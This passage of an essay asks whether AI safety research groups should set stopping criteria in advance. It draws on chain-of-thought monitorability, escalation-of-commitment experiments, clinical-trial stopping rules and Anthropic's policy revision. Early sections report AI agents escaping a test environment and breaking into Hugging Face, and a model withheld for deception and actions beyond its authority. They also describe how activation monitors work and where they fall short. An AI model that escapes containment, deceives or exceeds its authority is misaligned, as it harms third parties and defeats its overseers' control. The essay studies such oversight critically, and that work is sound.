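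The rule against showing graders the reasoning is hard to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a researcher at Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Even perfect compliance would leave the other causes of reduced monitorability in place, such as larger models needing less chain of thought.

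Developers could address that cause by using a smaller model that reasons at length, which can sometimes match a larger model that writes less. According to Inc. Russia's account of OpenAI's research, the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. If only one company did this, it would have higher costs and slower answers than its competitors.

Auditing a model by means other than its chain of thought is a hedging action. OpenAI stressed the need for such methods in its September overview and had already begun to add them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The classifiers do a similar job to the linear probes that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's experiment. The whole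 system adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

There is some evidence that the hedge works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI already knew what had happened, and parts of the system still read the model's reasoning, so the replay doesn't establish how well the hedge would work if that reasoning became uninformative.

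Outsiders will soon test the assumption too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that the "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

### Which score would change a decision?

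OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is a false alarm. This rule works only if the monitors detect the violation, and it doesn't specify what OpenAI should do if the monitors become less reliable.

The company's broader policies leave that to judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but it names no score that a model must reach. The September guidelines do recommend blocking thresholds for a related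 property, how often models recognise that they are being tested.

Developers' safety policies also contain general conditions for halting work. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these apply when a company's safeguards are insufficient for the risks. A monitor that performs poorly enough could meet such a condition, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

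Lower monitorability has evidently led OpenAI to add safeguards, but on its record so far it has not been enough by itself to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra monitoring, despite the fall in monitorability. It then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reasons reported in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* were the model's deception and actions beyond its authority. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the further decline in monitorability.

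Pachocki came closer to an abandonment criterion on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The OpenAI study had linked lower perplexity, which means better prediction, to better reasoning without written steps.

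*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, on the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses. Pachocki forecasts further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not propose that range as a limit. Models can also improve greatly with little change in perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values although they were almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning adds capability without lowering perplexity, and wants to use other measures as well.

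About a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the first shared safety check should focus on monitorability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they didn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI could define both using its existing tests, for example by promising not to train past a stated perplexity until monitors reach a stated g-mean under adversarial conditions. Its competitors would have to accept something similar, because OpenAI's argument for shared rules is that a company that holds back alone falls behind.

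### The advance record

OpenAI's effort to keep reasoning readable gets the second grade, a stated goal without a threshold. Its researchers helped identify the assumption and its weaknesses in 2025, and the company now calls preserving monitorability a core research goal. It has not said how far the score could fall before it would stop training or withhold a model. The 30-minute rule doesn't raise the grade, because it ends a suspicious activity, not reliance on the monitors. The grade applies only to OpenAI, since the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would need a separate check.

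## Whether criteria set in advance lead to better decisions

Most of the groups in the cases so far, including OpenAI, did not name a result that would make them stop. It is unclear whether naming one would have improved their decisions. The best evidence would compare alignment research groups that wrote down stopping rules with similar groups that did not, but no such comparison seems to exist. The indirect evidence comes mainly from experiments on business decisions and from clinical trials, where written stopping rules are routine.

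### Experiments on escalation of commitment

The usual argument for a written rule is that people judge a plan badly once they have chosen it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this on 240 business students, who played a manager at a struggling company. Some first decided which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research and development. Half of these students then read that over the next five years their division had kept losing money while the other recovered, and half read the opposite. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two.

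Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who got bad news gave their original choice 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13.0 million. Those who got good news gave it 46.0 percent, or about $9.2 million. The gap was smaller among students who read that somebody else had made the first decision. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, give the usual explanation that people invest more to justify their earlier choice.

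Later experiments weaken this well-known finding. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's exercise to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 people. On average, participants put about as much into their original choice after bad news (54.1 percent) as after good news (about 55 percent). The researchers also pointed out that Staw's students had too little information to tell which division offered the better return, so backing the losing one was not necessarily a mistake.

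*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reused the original scenario, also with 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first decision. The study left out the original step in which students who made the first decision wrote a short justification of it. Writing a justification might help commit people to a decision, and research groups often publish justifications of their agendas. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found little escalation.

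*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for the original result. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of research on the many possible causes of escalation, so it bears only indirectly on whether a written rule prevents it. Another meta-analysis pooled 98 results on the sunk-cost effect, the closely related tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. It found clear evidence of the effect, but its size varied with the kind of decision. The tendency is probably real but uneven, so carrying on after a bad result does not by itself show that a research group is escalating.

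### Do minimum targets help?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets beforehand and change policy if the results fell short. This is the closest the laboratory research comes to an abandonment criterion. Making failure less threatening also worked well, as did judging people by how they reached a decision instead of by its outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the study. The attempt failed, but it tested the effect of holding people accountable, not the effect of minimum targets.

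A later experiment, on managers deciding whether to keep a failing new product, was less favourable to targets. Managers who committed in advance to a stopping rule of their own escalated about as much as before. The researchers thought this was because accurate rules are hard to set in complicated situations. The managers also distorted the sales information to make the launch look more successful than it was. Both problems shrank when an informed outsider set the rule.

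This is awkward for research groups, which normally write their own criteria. It also suggests that who sets and applies a rule may matter as much as the rule itself. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), who studied a real organisation instead of students, found support, under some conditions, for having different people make the first and later decisions. Field data from banking are consistent with this, since banks became less committed to failing loans after their top managers changed.

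A group that can't set a sensible threshold can still decide in advance when to reconsider. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, people were less likely to stick with a failing course of action if they had planned to deliberate at a particular point. Google DeepMind's flexible two-week rule is more like a planned review than a fixed target.

*Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, which found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment to a course of action. The leader of a research group who drops an agenda may therefore lose some standing with staff or donors, even if the decision is right. A published criterion might reduce that loss, because the leader would be keeping their word by stopping.

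### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a stronger reason than most to stop a study early. If a new drug clearly works, patients in the comparison group should get it, and if it clearly doesn't, patients taking it should stop. Researchers therefore plan to check the data at several points during a trial, but each extra check increases the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Suppose a drug has no effect. A single test at the 5 percent level will wrongly find one 5 percent of the time. If the researchers test five times at equal intervals, and stop as soon as a result reaches the 5 percent level, they will wrongly find an effect about 14 percent of the time. (If the five looks were independent, the figure would be 23 percent, but each look includes all the earlier data.)

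Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. One standard method, due to Stuart Pocock, uses a significance level of about 1.6 percent at all five looks. Another, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, relaxes with each look. At the first look, it requires a result that would occur by chance only about once in 200,000 trials, and at the last it uses a level of about 4 percent. Both methods keep the overall rate of false positives at 5 percent.

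Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, because it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues to the end. In an invented trial with 100 pairs of patients, one patient in each pair gets the new drug and the other gets the old one, and the researchers record who does better. The new drug must win in at least 61 pairs to pass, and its makers hope it will win in 65 percent. Halfway through, it has won only 22 of 50, so it needs 39 of the remaining 50. Even if its true win rate is 65 percent, the chance of that is about 3 percent. The researchers could reasonably stop, although they haven't shown that the drug is useless.

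Stopping for futility is the closer model for abandoning a research agenda, because a group can decide to stop without proving that the idea is wrong. The procedures are easier to apply to an agenda than the calculation, which relies on an agreed outcome, a fixed number of patients and a stated target for the drug's effect. An agenda may have no equivalent to any of these. Trial researchers decide in advance when they will look at the results, and stopping early often requires much stronger evidence than stopping later. An independent committee usually examines the interim results, so the people who designed the treatment don't decide alone whether it is failing.

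### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a research agenda. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group gives its agenda a 40 percent chance of being transformative, meaning it would greatly improve people's ability to make advanced AI safe. A transformative agenda would beat the baseline on 60 percent of practical tests, while any other would still beat it on 15 percent, through luck or because a few tasks happen to suit it.

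A transformative agenda therefore loses a test 40 percent of the time, and any other agenda loses 85 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agenda is transformative after k straight losses is:

P(transformative after k losses) = 0.4 × 0.4ᵏ / (0.4 × 0.4ᵏ + 0.6 × 0.85ᵏ)

The table shows this chance and how many agendas of each kind a group would drop if it stopped after that many losses at the start.

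| Opening losses | Chance that the agenda is transformative | Transformative agendas dropped | Other agendas dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | none | none |
| 1 | 24% | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | 72% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 61% |
| 4 | 3% | 2.6% | 52% |

Stopping after one loss would be a poor rule, since it discards 40 percent of the agendas worth keeping. Stopping after three discards only 6.4 percent of them and still removes 61 percent of the agendas not worth keeping. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who study innovation managers, call persisting with a failing project a commission error and dropping a promising one an omission error. No rule in the table avoids both, and waiting for a fourth loss instead of stopping after three leads to fewer omission errors but more commission errors.

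Wins carry more weight than losses in this example. Each loss multiplies the odds that the agenda is transformative by 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47, while each win multiplies them by 0.6/0.15, or 4. One win therefore nearly cancels two losses, and an agenda with that record still has a 37 percent chance of being transformative. A funder who ignored this, reviewing agendas repeatedly and cancelling each at its first loss, would drop 92 percent of the transformative ones within five tests.

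The calculation assumes that each test provides separate evidence. If three tests use the same badly trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), one fault could explain all three losses. If the first result always determines the other two, three losses count as one, and the chance that the agenda is transformative is still 24 percent, not 6.5. If the tests are equally likely to share a single result or to be independent, three losses leave a 17 percent chance, and the three-loss rule drops 23 percent of transformative agendas instead of 6.4.

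The negative results that led Google DeepMind's team to cut back SAE research are only partly independent of one another. They came from different tasks and groups, but SAEs trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

The answer also depends on how soon a good agenda should start winning. If a transformative agenda wins only 30 percent of its early tests because its tools are still crude, three losses leave a 27 percent chance that it is transformative, and the three-loss rule drops about a third of such agendas. Supporters and critics can therefore disagree about whether to stop even when they agree about every result. If a group writes down its own estimates beforehand, people can at least see where they disagree.

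### The case against fixed criteria

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that no single moment shows a research programme to be finished. In his account, a programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its researchers won't give up, and other assumptions that they adjust when an experiment goes wrong. The programme is progressive while these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It is degenerating when the adjustments only explain away existing results, although it can still recover.

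One of his examples was William Prout's suggestion, in 1815, that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine was an obvious problem, because even careful measurements put its weight at about 35.5. A century later, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. A chemist with a sensible criterion for abandoning hypotheses would have given up on Prout's long before then. A recent and much less dramatic case is the return of debate, which theorists redesigned after OpenAI had stopped its experiments.

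Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that if a programme can always recover, Lakatos's standard never gives anyone a reason to stop. Lakatos answered that people may continue with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record, but that journals may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money. His view is therefore compatible with abandonment criteria, because a group can use them to decide where to put its effort without claiming that the idea it drops is false. A slow but correct idea is at greater risk if every group relies on the same tests, since all of them may then drop it at once.

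IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) argues that sticking with a past decision can provide stability. Stability also has some value in research, because people may need years to learn a difficult method, and fewer will try if they expect their group to abandon it after a few bad months.

Another objection is that people will work towards the criterion and neglect the goal. If a team's funding depends on beating a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts, the team has a reason to tune its method to the test dataset, weaken the probe or search for an easier task. In the worked example, an agenda that isn't transformative wins any one test 15 percent of the time. If the team tries five independent tasks and reports the best, it has a 56 percent chance of at least one win. Repeated looks at the data in a clinical trial cause the same problem. A group can reduce the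 problem by fixing the number of tests and having someone else choose them, but teams will still have a reason to do narrow work if the test is narrow.

Theoretical research is hardest to fit into this scheme because it may have nothing to test for years, and Richard Ngo argues that nobody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will pay off. Theorists can still name a proof they hope to find, a counterexample that would refute their approach or a definition that outsiders should be able to apply. Reaching such a target may mark progress without testing the agenda's assumptions, as with MIRI's proof about logical induction. For such work, a review by informed outsiders on a set date may be more useful than a score.

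### When a commitment begins to bind

Even a clear rule is useful only if people still follow it when that means giving up something they want. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a prominent recent test of this. It is relevant here because it had a trigger and a promised action, which most research agendas lack. However, the policy governs how the company develops and deploys its models and is not a research agenda, so a change to it is not evidence that a line of research has failed.

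The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

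Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. In 2023, the company had hoped its policy would encourage governments and competitors to adopt similar rules, but this had happened less than it had hoped. It had also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

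Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *TIME* that he understood the change but worried about losing clear thresholds. Without a point that forces a halt, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a pledge to pause matters mainly when there are strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the most obvious one.

How much the change counts against Anthropic depends on whether the company had learned something new. The original policy already allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state building dangerous AI. The new condition covers ordinary commercial rivalry, which Anthropic could have foreseen because it already had competitors in 2023. The slow progress of regulation was harder to predict, and a company that learns its rule rests on a false assumption has some reason to revise it. Anthropic also changed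 the policy openly instead of ignoring it, so outsiders could compare the two versions and criticise the changes.

Still, Anthropic had written the rule and could rewrite it. The experiment on new products found the same weakness in self-imposed rules, with much less at stake. In a clinical trial, a company that loosened its stopping rule after seeing poor results would have to explain itself to regulators. A research group that drops an agenda usually gives up less than a company that pauses its main product, so it may find its own rule easier to keep. But it can also rewrite the rule unless a funder or another outsider has a say.

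### The parts of a usable criterion

A group can avoid some of these problems by writing down seven things before it sees the results. The table applies them to an invented criterion for SAE research, based on the kind of test that Google DeepMind ran.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | SAE units match a model's concepts well enough to improve the detection of harmful behaviour |
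| Measure | AUROC on unfamiliar prompts, over four detection tasks that another team has chosen |
| Baseline | A linear probe with the same training data and the same amount of tuning |
| Threshold | The SAE method must beat the probe on at least two of the four tasks |
| Date | Twelve months after the first SAEs are ready |
| Person who decides | A research leader who did not start the agenda, advised by one outside researcher |
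| Conditions for return | A new SAE design beats the probe on at least two of the same four tasks |

The assumption comes first because it determines what a failure would mean. This test would be the wrong one, for example, for a group that hopes SAEs will help people notice unexpected problems. The baseline also needs to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind's linear probe was nearly perfect, so the other team should choose tasks on which the probe makes a fair number of mistakes.

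The threshold should reflect which error the group most wants to avoid. With the figures from the worked example, and assuming independent tests, a rule that requires at least two wins out of four would stop 18 percent of transformative agendas and 89 percent of the others. Requiring only one win would stop 3 percent and 52 percent. A group working alone on an idea might prefer the lenient rule, because nobody else would correct the mistake of stopping a transformative agenda. If several other groups are pursuing the same idea, the strict rule does less harm to the field.

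The date should allow enough time for a fair attempt and still leave time to do something else. The person who decides should be free to overrule the criterion, since the test itself may prove faulty, but should have to publish the reason. The group should also say who may change the criterion and how much notice they must give. Otherwise, a team could replace its threshold a week before the results arrive and still claim to have followed its rule.

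Setting conditions for returning to an agenda makes it easier to stop, because the group does not have to decide whether to abandon it for good. These conditions are most useful when someone outside the group can meet them. The DeepMind team's conditions for returning to SAEs were too vague for that. With a condition like the one in the table, anyone who built a better SAE could run the four tasks and send the team the scores.
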